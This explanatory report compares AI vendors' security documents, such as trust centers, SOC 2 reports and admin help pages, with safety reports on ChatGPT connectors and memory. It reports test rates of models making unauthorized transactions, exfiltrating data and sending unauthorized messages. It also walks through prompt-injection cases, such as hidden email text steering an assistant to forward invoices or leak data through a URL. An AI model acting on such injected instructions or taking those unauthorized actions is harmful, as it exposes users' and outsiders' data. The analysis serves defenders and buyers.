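# Can AI vendors' trust centers and admin documents replace safety reports on connectors and memory?

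## Trust centers, audits, admin pages and risk reports: what each document is

Companies that sell AI assistants to businesses publish two kinds of documents about safety. Their security and legal teams produce audit reports, certificates, whitepapers, contracts and settings guides, many of which they post in a web portal called a trust center. Their safety researchers produce system cards, which report how a model or product behaved in tests and what risks remain. When a vendor adds a feature to an assistant that businesses already use, it tends to extend the security documents to cover the feature, but often publishes no system card for it.

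Suppose an administrator at a company with ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's assistant for large organizations, has to decide whether to allow two features that staff want: memory and a connector for the company's email. A connector lets the assistant read from or act in another service (OpenAI has called connectors "apps" since December 2025). Searching an inbox through one is a read action, while sending a reply is a write action because it changes something outside the chat. Memory carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones. It can also help ChatGPT decide whether to call a connector and how to word the request, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026).

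The administrator would probably begin with OpenAI's help page, *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. An administrator can allow ChatGPT to read mail but not send it, decide in advance what happens when OpenAI adds new actions, and choose how often ChatGPT must ask permission. The approval settings run from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and the two loosest let ChatGPT do more than read without asking. In Enterprise, new connectors generally start switched off, though new workspaces come with a selected set on. In ChatGPT Business, connectors start switched on, so the administrator has to decide whether to turn them off.

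OpenAI also warns on that page that its safeguards "do not eliminate third-party or prompt-injection risk". Prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in content the assistant reads, such as an incoming email, cause it to act against its user's wishes. OpenAI gives no figure there for the remaining risk. The administrator then goes to the trust center and finds audit reports and certificates, but may not find a safety report on the email connector or on memory anywhere. A buyer of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, would start from similar material. Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions* promotes connectors, memory and a list of compliance credentials, and puts its security features under the heading "Made to pass security review".

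### Who writes the documents and who checks them

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | What it describes | How it changes | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust center | Vendor | Nobody as a whole; auditors check some items in it | The vendor's security and privacy evidence | The vendor posts updates | Anyone for the front page; some files need an account or a confidentiality agreement |
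| SOC 2 report | Vendor's management and an accountant | A licensed accountant | One system and its controls | A new report, normally every year | Customers, prospects and others who know the system |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | The same body's auditors | How the organization manages information security | Periodic re-audits | Often anyone |
| Data processing agreement | Lawyers | Nobody in advance; regulators and courts can enforce it | Duties toward personal data | A new contract version | The parties; vendors often post the standard text |
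| Security whitepaper | Vendor | Usually nobody outside | Architecture, safeguards and settings | Irregular revisions | Often anyone |
| Admin help page | Vendor | Usually nobody outside | Settings and defaults | At any time | Usually anyone |
| System card | Developer | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Risks, tests, results and safeguards | With a release, or by addendum | Usually anyone |

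Some documents in a trust center are public and others are restricted. On OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, anyone can see the ISO 27001 certificate, but only authenticated users can open the latest SOC 2 report. OpenAI has also posted a notice there of its research on catching misbehavior in reasoning models, but that research concerns how models reason, and an administrator could not use it to judge an email connector. Business customers can request copies of Anthropic's compliance documents through Anthropic's own portal. Its credentials include ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages its AI work.

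Certificates and SOC 2 reports are different things, though vendors list them side by side. To award an ISO 27001 certificate, a certification body audits an organization's information security policies, responsibilities and risk assessments and confirms that they conform to the standard. arc42's *SOC 2* notes that a SOC 2 examination ends in a report, not a certificate. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president at the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), insists on the distinction in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, explaining that a licensed accountant signs an opinion with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. Strictly, only that opinion is an attestation, but here the word also covers certificates, except where the difference matters.

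A data processing agreement is a contract about personal data that the vendor handles for the customer. It typically covers permitted purposes, subcontractors, deletion and notice of breaches. OpenAI offers customers one as an addendum, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. The customer can enforce the agreement if the vendor mishandles data, but the agreement is not evidence that the vendor's safeguards work.

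Whitepapers and help pages describe the feature most directly, but only the vendor vouches for them. OpenAI's whitepaper on connectors is more than fifty pages long and ends with a revision history. In the June 2026 entry, OpenAI admits that when the first version came out, a control meant to stop staff from linking company accounts to personal ChatGPT workspaces did not yet work with its GitHub connector. Help pages can change with less notice. In July 2026 OpenAI called the approval settings on the admin page "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask"; by late November it had renamed all but "Always ask".

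The two documents also no longer agree. OpenAI says in the whitepaper that ChatGPT requires user confirmation before external write actions, but the newer help page describes a setting that lets administrators remove the prompt for some connectors. Two pages after that claim, the whitepaper itself describes a setting under which ChatGPT asks only before important or sensitive actions. The whitepaper also spends several pages on "sync", a feature that indexed company files in advance and that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Anyone who relied on the whitepaper alone in late 2026 would misjudge both points.

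Developers publish system cards when they release models. In a 2025 report to the OECD, Anthropic referred readers with questions about training data to the card for its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developer writes the card and usually runs most of the tests, although Anthropic has also had independent organizations test its models, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A card can also cover a product, such as the one OpenAI published in 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks in a web browser. That card includes results on prompt injection. A feature risk report is a comparable account of a single new feature, covering what it changes, what the developer tested and found, and what risk remains. An addendum to an existing system card would be enough.

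### How a SOC 2 examination works

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* explains that accountants offer SOC reports to companies that outsource work and need to assess the risks. SOC 2 reports cover controls over security and related matters, and the vendor's management starts the process.

Management chooses the services, the categories of criteria and, where relevant, the period that the report will cover, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011). The five categories are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is required and management chooses from the rest, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria*. OpenAI's latest report covers every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's processing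 is complete, accurate and authorized. That category is the closest of the five to the question of whether an assistant did what its user asked.

The system description comes next and covers the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data behind the service. Management is responsible for it, although Linford & Co, an audit firm, says the auditor often drafts it for the company to review. The AICPA sets nine criteria for what a description must contain. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) highlights two of them, the vendor's principal commitments to its customers and any significant system incidents. Management then asserts in writing that the description is fair and the controls are sound, and the accountant examines both claims.

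In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on the description and on the design of the controls at one date. A Type II report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. For example, a control might require managers to review staff access to customer data every quarter. For Type I, the accountant assesses whether these reviews would meet the criteria if done properly, and for Type II, the accountant also looks for evidence that they took place.

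OpenAI's current report is Type II and covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. OpenAI has reworded its approval settings since then, so an administrator cannot tell from the dates alone whether the accountant examined settings similar to the current ones.

The report covers the controls that management includes in the description, because those are the controls the accountant tests. According to the Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the opinion concerns "controls stated in the description" and whether they give reasonable assurance that the vendor met its service commitments under the chosen criteria. If a vendor has promised to encrypt stored email and restrict who can reach it, the accountant can test key management and access rights. If the vendor has made no commitment about how often its assistant obeys instructions hidden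 in an email, the accountant has no commitment to test that behavior against. A vendor could list a prompt-injection monitor among its controls, and the accountant might then confirm that the monitor ran and that staff reviewed its alerts. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show what share of attacks got through.

Management may also leave a subcontractor's controls out of the description, which is called the carve-out method. For instance, OpenAI hosts ChatGPT Enterprise on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so if OpenAI's report carved out Microsoft, readers would need Microsoft's own audit report to learn about those controls.

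A buyer can see little of this from outside. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products each audit covers, with a tick for ChatGPT Enterprise under SOC 2. Connectors and memory have no rows of their own. The audit's system description may well include them, but the administrator has to open the SOC 2 report to find out. That report is for people who know the system and its risks, including prospective customers and regulators. A vendor that wants something for the general public can commission a SOC 3 report, which omits most of the detail.

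The SOC 2 criteria may soon change. The AICPA has opened its control criteria for comment until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November 2026 it also sought comment on the criteria for the system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

### Four kinds of risk

"Safe" can mean several things to the administrator with the email connector, and the documents are easier to compare with the meanings kept apart.

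Data protection risk is the chance that information reaches someone who should not have it, or that the vendor keeps or uses it improperly. An employee's mail might appear in a colleague's search results, or stay on a server after its deletion date.

Misuse is deliberate harm by the person using the feature. A dishonest employee could have the assistant search years of correspondence for material to blackmail a coworker. This would violate no permissions, because the employee is entitled to read that correspondence.

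In this report, "manipulation" can mean either that an outsider steers the assistant or that the assistant unduly influences its own user. Outsiders typically use prompt injection. For example, a supplier's email might contain hidden text telling the assistant to forward recent invoices to another address. If the assistant also stores that text in memory, the instruction may still affect what it does next week. An assistant could unduly influence its user by drawing on what it remembers of their worries to push them toward a decision.

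Autonomous-action risk can arise without an attacker or bad intent, as when an assistant asked to tidy up a thread deletes a contract. OpenAI warns of this risk in its whitepaper, telling administrators who add custom connectors that model errors during write actions could cause data loss.

One event can fall under more than one heading. When a hidden instruction makes the assistant send out invoices, the cause is manipulation by an outsider and the result is a data breach. Data protection measures address only part of this problem. For example, OpenAI keeps login credentials away from the model, so an injected instruction is less likely to extract them. But the attacker in this example doesn't need the credentials, because the assistant already has access to the mailbox.

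### Six questions for a feature risk report

The questions below are this reference's own criteria, not a standards body's. A vendor could answer them in any document, including a whitepaper or help page.

1. What does the feature newly allow? For an email connector the answer might be searching a whole mailbox and sending messages in the user's name.
2. Who could cause harm through it, and who could suffer harm? The second group includes people outside the company who write to an employee and never agreed to have an assistant read their mail.
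3. What did the developer test on the feature as shipped? Tests of the underlying model alone leave out the connector, its approval prompts and its monitors.
4. What were the results, in numbers? OpenAI writes in its whitepaper that its training methods "have measurably increased resistance" to prompt injection, and gives no measurement. An answer would state how many attacks the testers tried and how many succeeded.
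5. Which safeguards apply, and what is the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once they are in place? The answer should distinguish safeguards that are always on from those that an administrator has to enable.
6. Why did the developer judge release acceptable? That calls for a reason, ideally a threshold set before the tests, and the name or role of whoever made the decision.

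## The case that security and admin documents are enough

A vendor could reply that nobody needs a separate report to answer those six questions, because connectors and memory are ordinary business software and the documents buyers already use to judge such software cover them well enough. OpenAI doesn't argue this outright, and it doesn't mention a system card or a feature risk report in its whitepaper on connectors. A defender has to assemble the case from OpenAI's statements and actions.

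### Six arguments

OpenAI comes closest to arguing that a connector mainly adds a path for data. It writes in the whitepaper that ChatGPT can reach only what the user is already entitled to see, and that plugins, the packages in which it now distributes many connectors, grant no access of their own. An employee who connects Outlook could already search the same mailbox and forward the same messages by hand. On this view, the main new risk is that data leaks along the way, and the usual protections against leaks are encryption, access rules and retention limits. Memory can be treated the same way, as stored text that an administrator can turn off. OpenAI states the premise about access, but the conclusion that data protection documents are therefore enough is an inference.

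In the whitepaper, OpenAI describes its controls as part of an independently audited security program and refers readers to the trust center for continuously updated material. Outside audits and regular updates would give these documents some advantage over system cards. A developer writes the card about its own model, whereas the accountant who signs a SOC 2 opinion works for a separate firm. A card also mostly describes a model at release, while OpenAI reworked its admin help page at least twice between July and November 2026.

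Another argument is that admin settings give customers control. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* tells customers that "you stay in control", because they decide which tools and data an agent can use, what it can do and when it needs approval. A defender would go further than OpenAI does and argue that a company that could have only these settings or a safety report should take the settings. On this view, a system card might tell the administrator how often an attack succeeded in tests, but that doesn't prevent the attack, while a setting that keeps the assistant from emailing anyone outside the company stops the message.

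The other two arguments are inferences from practice. The first is that OpenAI has already evaluated the model. An email contains the same words whether an employee pastes it into ChatGPT or a connector fetches it, so a second report might largely repeat the first. The second is that separate reports would be a lot of work. OpenAI added 66 single-connector plugins to Codex, its coding agent, on a single day in June 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). It is hard to imagine anyone writing or reading 66 useful safety reports for that launch.

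This argument is stronger for connectors that only read data than for those that can also act. Hostile text in a pasted email can distort ChatGPT's answer, but it can't cause ChatGPT to send an email if ChatGPT has no way to do so. With a connector that can send mail, the same model making the same mistake can email someone. A test of the model without the connector would measure that risk only if it included a comparable tool.

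The remaining argument is that a customer can enforce a data processing agreement, whereas a system card is not a contract with the customer. But a contract helps only if it covers the feature. In June 2026, OpenAI noted in the whitepaper that its agreement for health data protected under US law did not yet cover connectors.

### One request, from sign-in to log entry

Before an employee can have ChatGPT find a supplier's latest price list in Outlook and email it to a colleague in purchasing, an administrator must enable the connector for the workspace and for the employee's role. OpenAI lets administrators give one group access to Google Drive, for example, and another group access to Notion. According to OpenAI's release notes, eligible permissions from different roles have been combined since August 2026. An employee with two roles therefore keeps a permission that either role grants,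 so switching it off in only one of them may have no effect.

The employee then signs in to Microsoft, sees the permissions ChatGPT is requesting, and accepts them. ChatGPT receives a token, a digital credential that lets it act within those permissions, but never sees the password. According to OpenAI's admin help page, some Outlook actions also require the company's Microsoft administrator to approve the permission for the whole organization.

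Because the token carries the employee's rights, the search can't reach a mailbox the employee couldn't open. OpenAI says the connector fetches only the passages it needs and doesn't build a lasting index of the mail. If the company withdraws the employee's access at Microsoft, later searches reflect the change. OpenAI encrypts the long-lived credential, uses it to create a short-lived one, and discards the short-lived one almost immediately after the call. Neither credential goes into the text the model reads.

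Finding the price list takes a read action and sending it takes a write action. The administrator can allow all actions of either kind or choose them one by one. If the administrator allows only reads, the employee gets the price list but has to send it by hand. If writes are on, ChatGPT may show a card with the connector's name and the proposed action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists the possible answers, including declining and allowing the action once. Employees in a company workspace can't choose to allow everything from then on, although users with personal accounts sometimes can.

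Finally, OpenAI logs each request to the connector and each response in a separate entry. An entry gives the time, the workspace, the user's email address, the connector and usually a conversation identifier. The request entry also contains what ChatGPT sent to Outlook, and the response entry contains what came back. OpenAI aims to get 99 percent of entries into a log file within 30 minutes. Nobody can alter a file once OpenAI has written it. OpenAI keeps each file for only 30 days, so a company that wants a longer record has to download copies.

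This is good evidence for the case that security and admin documents are enough, because ordinary code or a person carries out most of these checks, and they don't depend on the model's judgment. Customers can also try many of the checks themselves. OpenAI recommends starting with a pilot group of employees who have different levels of access, having them run the same prompts, and confirming that each sees only what they should. It would be much harder for a customer to repeat a developer's safety tests on a model. However, the suggested pilot checks only permissions, so it would not test how the assistant responds to a hostile email.

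The log is weaker evidence than it first appears. OpenAI documents no field that records whether the employee approved an action or why ChatGPT chose it. The sample entries list the account's user as the actor, so if an attacker caused ChatGPT to send a message, it would presumably appear under the employee's name, and an investigator would have to go back to the conversation to learn more. Coverage has also become less certain. OpenAI promised a log of all connector calls in *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, the July 2026 Malay edition of its admin help page. On the current English page, it tells administrators to confirm coverage for each connector before relying on the logs. ChatGPT Business customers don't get the logging platform.

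The chain of checks also depends on the employee making the request and the employee's own account carrying it out, and neither is always the case. Teams can build workspace agents, which are shared assistants for repeated tasks, and the builder can connect an agent through one account that everybody uses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* warns that if the builder connects a personal account, other people may be able to see data and take actions as the builder. In that case, ChatGPT has given them access they did not have before.

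The request may not come from an employee either. Since August 2026, a new Gmail message has been able to start a task in ChatGPT if an administrator has turned the feature on, so a stranger could start one by sending an email. The task still has only the access that its owner granted, and OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that the task pauses when an action needs approval. But the description of a connector as a pipe between two systems leaves out this change in who can start an action.

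### A rule about recipients

The best evidence that controls can work better than reports is OpenAI's parameter constraints, which are rules about what information ChatGPT may enter when it uses a tool. In the whitepaper, OpenAI gives the example of an email tool whose "to" field accepts only addresses at approved domains, such as the domain of the company using ChatGPT.

In the earlier example, hidden text in a supplier's email gets ChatGPT to send invoices to an attacker. Without the rule, the number of invoices that get out depends on how often the trick works and how often employees approve the message without noticing the address. With the rule, the email tool would refuse the attacker's address even if the trick worked every time and employees approved every message. The administrator could therefore do without a published attack success rate for this one harm.

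ChatGPT can also take the rule into account before it tries to send anything, explain any conflict to the employee and suggest a version of the request that complies. Administrators can write similar rules about sharing files and about which code repositories ChatGPT may read.

But the rule checks an address and nothing else.

| What ChatGPT tries to do | Does the rule stop it? |
|---|---|
| Email invoices to an attacker outside the company | Yes, if the attacker's domain is not on the list |
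| Email a colleague last year's price list by mistake | No |
| Tell a colleague, falsely, that a supplier has new bank details | No |
| Email a confidential salary file to the whole company | No |
| Share a file with an outsider through Google Drive | No, that needs its own rule |
| Delete an email | No |

The false message about bank details may be the most worrying of these. An attacker could plant it in a supplier's email, and it would reach the purchasing department from a coworker's real account, so every address involved would be legitimate. To judge this risk, the administrator needs to know how often such attacks work and how often people catch them. The rule made that information unnecessary only for outside mail.

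Even for outside mail, much depends on how the administrator writes the rule. The whitepaper's example covers only the "to" field of one sending action. If the tool has cc and bcc fields, or a separate forwarding action, those need rules too. If a company approves a public email domain so that staff can write to customers, the rule also allows mail to any attacker with an account there.

Builders of workspace agents can set similar rules for a single agent, but OpenAI also states clearly that these rules restrict only the agent's requests, not the results. A builder might forbid searches for the word "confidential", but a search for something else could still return an email that contains the word.

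Companies also have to choose to use these rules. In the whitepaper's setup checklist, OpenAI marks parameter constraints as optional, for higher-risk workflows. The current admin help page doesn't mention them. It does describe a "Manage domains" setting, but OpenAI says this restricts which accounts employees may connect. An administrator who entered the company's domain there might wrongly believe that ChatGPT could no longer email outsiders.

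### When ChatGPT has to ask

For messages that pass the rule, the approval prompt is the employee's main chance to catch a mistake. The whitepaper is inconsistent about that prompt, most starkly for custom connectors. OpenAI describes these connectors' write operations as "designed to always require explicit user confirmation", yet its loosest privacy setting allows "broader app use" subject only to OpenAI's own protections.

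The release notes show that the strict statements don't describe the default. On June 8, 2026, the same month as the whitepaper's latest revision, OpenAI introduced a setting, and made it the default, under which ChatGPT reads freely but asks before actions that may have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. A write action that met none of those conditions could go ahead without a prompt.

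The current settings work similarly under new names. The default is "Allow low-risk actions", which lets ChatGPT carry out low-risk actions by itself. For other actions, it may ask the user or refuse. OpenAI says that sending an email, editing a file, changing who can see something and making a purchase are examples of actions that may need more review. So the employee with the price list would probably still see a prompt before the message went out. The employee would not see one if the administrator had chosen "Allow all actions" for Outlook. OpenAI warns that this setting carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard workspace-wide menu, so administrators normally have to select it for each connector separately.

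Workspace agents follow different rules. Their write actions start at "Always ask", but OpenAI lets the person who builds the agent switch some of them to "Never ask". That person may work in sales or purchasing and have no security role. An administrator with strict approval settings for ordinary conversations can't assume that they also apply to agents built by colleagues.

An administrator who chooses "Allow low-risk actions" is trusting OpenAI to tell low-risk actions from the others. OpenAI publishes examples of actions it treats as risky, but not how often it misclassifies them. "Always ask" avoids that problem, but people who see a prompt before every search may stop reading the prompts. Both settings are real controls, but choosing sensibly between them takes the kind of test results that a feature risk report would contain, which weakens the claim that controls matter more than reports.

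### Defaults, future actions and unvetted connectors

If an administrator never changes the settings, OpenAI's defaults apply, and those defaults have become looser. In December 2025, connectors were off by default for ChatGPT Enterprise. In summer 2026, OpenAI began turning on a set of popular ones in new workspaces. In the whitepaper, OpenAI advises administrators to review the list before letting other users in. Existing workspaces keep their settings, and each employee generally still has to connect an account, so the change does not by itself expose anyone's mail. But in new workspaces, these connectors are now allowed unless an administrator turns them off.

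Administrators can also approve actions before OpenAI adds them. If they select both "Read actions" and "Write actions" for a connector, OpenAI preselects a setting that switches on every action it adds later. They can change this to allow only new read actions or none. OpenAI was more cautious earlier, in April 2026, when it added Outlook actions for sending mail on behalf of a shared mailbox and deleting events from shared calendars, and told administrators to review them before enabling them. With the automatic setting, additions like these could reach employees without review, unless Microsoft's separate permissions delayed them.

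This weakens the argument that a single admin decision is enough. The administrator's approval in June might have covered searching and drafting, and by autumn the same approval could also cover deleting. If OpenAI had published a risk report on the Outlook connector in June, the report would also have needed updating, but it would at least show readers which actions OpenAI had tested.

Custom connectors are the largest exception. Companies can link ChatGPT to their own or other firms' software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools. OpenAI says in the whitepaper that it does not vet or certify these connectors. It screens their prompts, blocks known malicious domains and moderates the calls ChatGPT makes to them, and it tells companies to connect only to software they know and trust. Data sent to a custom connector leaves the environment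 OpenAI protects and is subject to the other party's terms.

Several of the six arguments are much weaker for these connectors. OpenAI's auditors do not examine the outside firm's servers just because a customer has connected to them, and OpenAI's data commitments do not bind that firm. The model may be the one OpenAI evaluated, but it reads content and tool descriptions from a source OpenAI has not checked. The administrator still has the controls, and OpenAI leaves the customer to decide what to trust.

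### How current the whitepaper is

The revision history at the back of the whitepaper has three entries, and OpenAI describes it as a transparent record of all material updates. The November 19, 2025 entry covers sharper diagrams and a clarification about connectors that administrators set up centrally. On December 15, 2025, OpenAI renamed connectors "apps", added a section on connectors with their own buttons and forms, and clarified that custom connectors are third-party services. The June 2026 entry lists 13 changes, including new sections on write actions, plugins and parameter constraints.

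That is more than many vendors' whitepapers offer, and OpenAI used the June entry to acknowledge the earlier gap in its GitHub controls. But OpenAI announced write actions for its Google and Microsoft connectors on March 13, 2026, according to its release notes. These actions were meant to let ChatGPT draft emails in Outlook and set up meetings. The whitepaper had no sections on write capabilities and action controls until June, so for about three months, administrators deciding whether ChatGPT should write to company accounts had to rely on help pages for that information.

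The June edition also went out of date quickly. In it, OpenAI wrote that companies using their own encryption keys would get sync, the file-indexing feature, at some future date. They got it on July 15, and by October 16 OpenAI had retired sync. None of the 13 items in the revision history mentions that new workspaces now start with connectors on, a change administrators would want to know about.

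OpenAI keeps its help pages more current, but changes to them are harder to track. In July the admin page still described connectors as off by default in Enterprise workspaces. By early September OpenAI had added the exception for new workspaces. The page shows when OpenAI last updated it but doesn't list what changed, so an administrator who read it in July would have to compare the two versions line by line. The argument from frequent revision is therefore half right. OpenAI does correct its documents, but it is slower to update the one that has a change log.

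In June, OpenAI deleted the whitepaper's section on using connectors in ChatGPT's agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out longer tasks by itself, and explained that the product was moving toward workspace agents. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), dated a week after those agents launched in April, covers permissions, logs and spending. It recommends that companies work out their own plans for review, rollback and incidents before they widely allow agents to write to other systems. The whitepaper's list of further reading doesn't include this overview. An administrator who relied on the whitepaper would learn how ChatGPT sends an email during a conversation, but not that a colleague might be able to build an agent that sends one without asking.

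## The case that new features need their own safety reports

The opposing argument is that harm comes from how a model combines with particular data, permissions and memories, which neither a system card nor an accountant's report describes. For example, a colleague may build an agent that sends email without asking. The model behind it may have done well on every test in its system card, and an accountant may have found OpenAI's access controls in good order. Whether the agent emails the wrong file still depends on how the model behaves with that mailbox, those permissions and whatever it has remembered.

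OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an example of a risk that comes from combining two features. ChatGPT could by then read email through a connector and also browse the web. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, telling ChatGPT to open an address on the attacker's server that ends with the text of the latest invoice. The server receives the whole address, including the invoice text, as soon as ChatGPT requests the page. Neither feature would leak the invoice by itself. A rule limiting who ChatGPT can email wouldn't help, since ChatGPT doesn't send an email. OpenAI restricted browsing to stored copies of pages once ChatGPT had called a connector, so that no live request went out. Someone who tested only the connector or only the browser could easily have missed the problem.

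OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes figures that show how much a model's surroundings can matter. They come from tests in simulated workplace software, including email, messaging and sales tools. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately tricky, so the rates are higher than in ordinary use.

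| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

For the older model, Sol, the policy cut the overall rate by more than half, so a figure for the bare model would have badly misdescribed the product. For Astra, the policy made little difference. This counts against requiring separate reports for new features, because as models improve, buyers may learn more about the product from a test of the model. But the table doesn't include results for companies whose administrators have chosen "Allow all actions", and an administrator considering that setting would want them.

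### What the AI Agent Index counted

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what vendors publish. It covers 30 agents, selected from 95 candidates. Agents are AI systems that can carry out multi-step tasks and change things outside the chat with limited supervision. Each one also had to be popular or come from a large or prominent developer. Thirteen are enterprise platforms, 12 are chat products and five work mainly through a browser or device.

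Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, and a second person checked every entry. They used only public information up to December 31, 2025, and ran no tests of their own. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23 percent replied, four of them with substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety fields across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. For 25 agents they found no internal safety results, and for 23 no information about testing by outsiders. Just four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (In one of the paper's case studies the count is two, but the rest of the paper and the project's website have four.)

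Compliance documents were much easier to find. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Since 25 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, at least 20 had a documented compliance standard but no such results. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the gap that worries people who want separate safety reports for new features.

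The figure of 135 needs careful interpretation. "None found" in the Index means that the researchers found nothing public, and they use plain "None" when they have confirmed that something doesn't exist. A company that tested its agent thoroughly, published nothing and ignored the researchers' email would look the same as one that never tested. The eight fields include guardrails and outside testing, but also benchmark scores and known incidents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. An agent's incidents field may be blank because nothing has gone wrong. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, partly because people had reported security concerns about it.

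Staufer and colleagues recorded only what developers published about the agent and left out features of the underlying model. A defender of the existing documents could object that OpenAI's tests of a model already cover the products built on it, so the Index counts unnecessary reports as missing. The researchers answer that dangerous behavior comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from its model. The Index doesn't settle that dispute, because it measures disclosure and not harm. It also counts whole agents, so it can't show how many connectors or memory features have a report.

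The snapshot is nearly a year old, and the researchers have revised it since they announced it in February 2026. The number of empty fields has risen from 198 to 227. In February, browser agents were missing the largest share of safety information, at 64 percent, followed by enterprise agents at 63 percent. In the revised paper, enterprise agents are missing the most, at 66 percent, and browser agents are missing 60 percent. The 2025 edition is still the latest on the AI Agent Index website, so there is no comparable count for 2026.

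### HubSpot's agents and their paperwork

Staufer and colleagues conclude that enterprise platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security, and they use HubSpot as an example. HubSpot sells software for managing sales, marketing and customer service, and its customers build Breeze agents by filling in templates. The person designing an agent makes most of the decisions during the design stage. Once the agent is deployed, a change in the customer database can trigger it, and it can then work through a task without anyone approving the steps, although approval is on by default.

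The researchers found certifications and trust center pages for Breeze, and a filter that screens the model's inputs and outputs. They also found that a security firm, Packetlabs, had tested its security by trying to break in, but HubSpot gave neither the method nor the results. They credit the design with some inherent safety because Breeze agents act mostly on a company's internal records and tools.

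That credit applies less to the Prospecting Agent, which researches potential customers and does personalized outreach to them. *Content Generation*, a page in HubSpot's trust center, lists two security controls for this agent: the outside company supplying the model retains no data, and outside companies don't train models on customer data. The security group OWASP keeps a well-known list of the ten main security risks for language models. HubSpot maps both controls only to the third item on that list, not to the first, which is prompt injection.

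Both controls are worth having, but neither covers how often the agent invents a discount or what it does when a prospect's website contains instructions addressed to it, which a sales manager might also want to know. Another entry on the page, for a "Content Agent" marked as live, still has the placeholder "Description of the new feature". HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* has a fuller list of 14 agents, with three controls for each, again mapped to outside frameworks.

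HubSpot calls these pages "AI Model Cards", so a buyer can't tell from a document's name what it covers. ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT and personnel departments, uses the term in yet another way. In the GPT-5.2 entry of its *Third Party LLM Model Cards*, ServiceNow cites OpenAI's system card as the source and explains that it offers the model as is. An administrator who reads that system card learns how OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, but not how a ServiceNow agent behaves with access to personnel files.

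The trail leaves out at least one known risk. The security firm AppOmni has described how ServiceNow's agents can discover one another, which creates openings for prompt injection. This risk comes from ServiceNow's setup, so OpenAI could hardly have found it by testing the model. The ServiceNow entry in the AI Agent Index's *AI Agents* cites AppOmni's work and includes a compliance list that isn't specific to the agents, but lists "None found" under safety evaluations.

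Enterprise vendors can publish a model card for a single feature. Okta, which sells login and identity software, has done so for an administrators' assistant that was still in beta. Its *Auth0 Security AI Agent Model Card* (2026) belongs to a series meant to cover intended uses, limitations, training and evaluation, though Okta says these cards are not technical reports.

### Looking for the missing reports

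In late 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the site where it posts system cards, had eight recent entries. None had connectors, apps, plugins or memory in its title, though this is only a partial check of whether OpenAI has published a report on connectors or memory. The entries covered an image generator, a voice product, a classifier for child abuse images and several versions of GPT-6. Four were addenda or updates to earlier cards.

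ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, provides an outside record of older cards. It captured OpenAI's safety page in August 2026, when the page linked to 14 cards and technical reports. Their subjects ranged from image generation in GPT-4o to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and again no title named connectors or memory. By early September, OpenAI had put the last four behind a "Load more" button.

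Some system cards, though, cover connectors without naming them in their titles. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists connectors, which give access to services such as Google Drive, among the things the product combines. OpenAI developed new tests on personal information for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that writes long reports from many sources. The GPT-5 card includes a test of hostile instructions that arrive through tools such as connectors.

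OpenAI has since dropped a prompt injection test called "Connectors" because, according to the Astra card, recent models do too well on it for the scores to distinguish them. It now relies on harder tests, in which Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. Gray Swan, an outside firm, got a less reassuring result using 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. An attacker can easily make 15 attempts, since email is free to send. With that many attempts at a scenario, the estimated chance of succeeding at least once was 8.5 percent, compared with 27 percent against the previous model.

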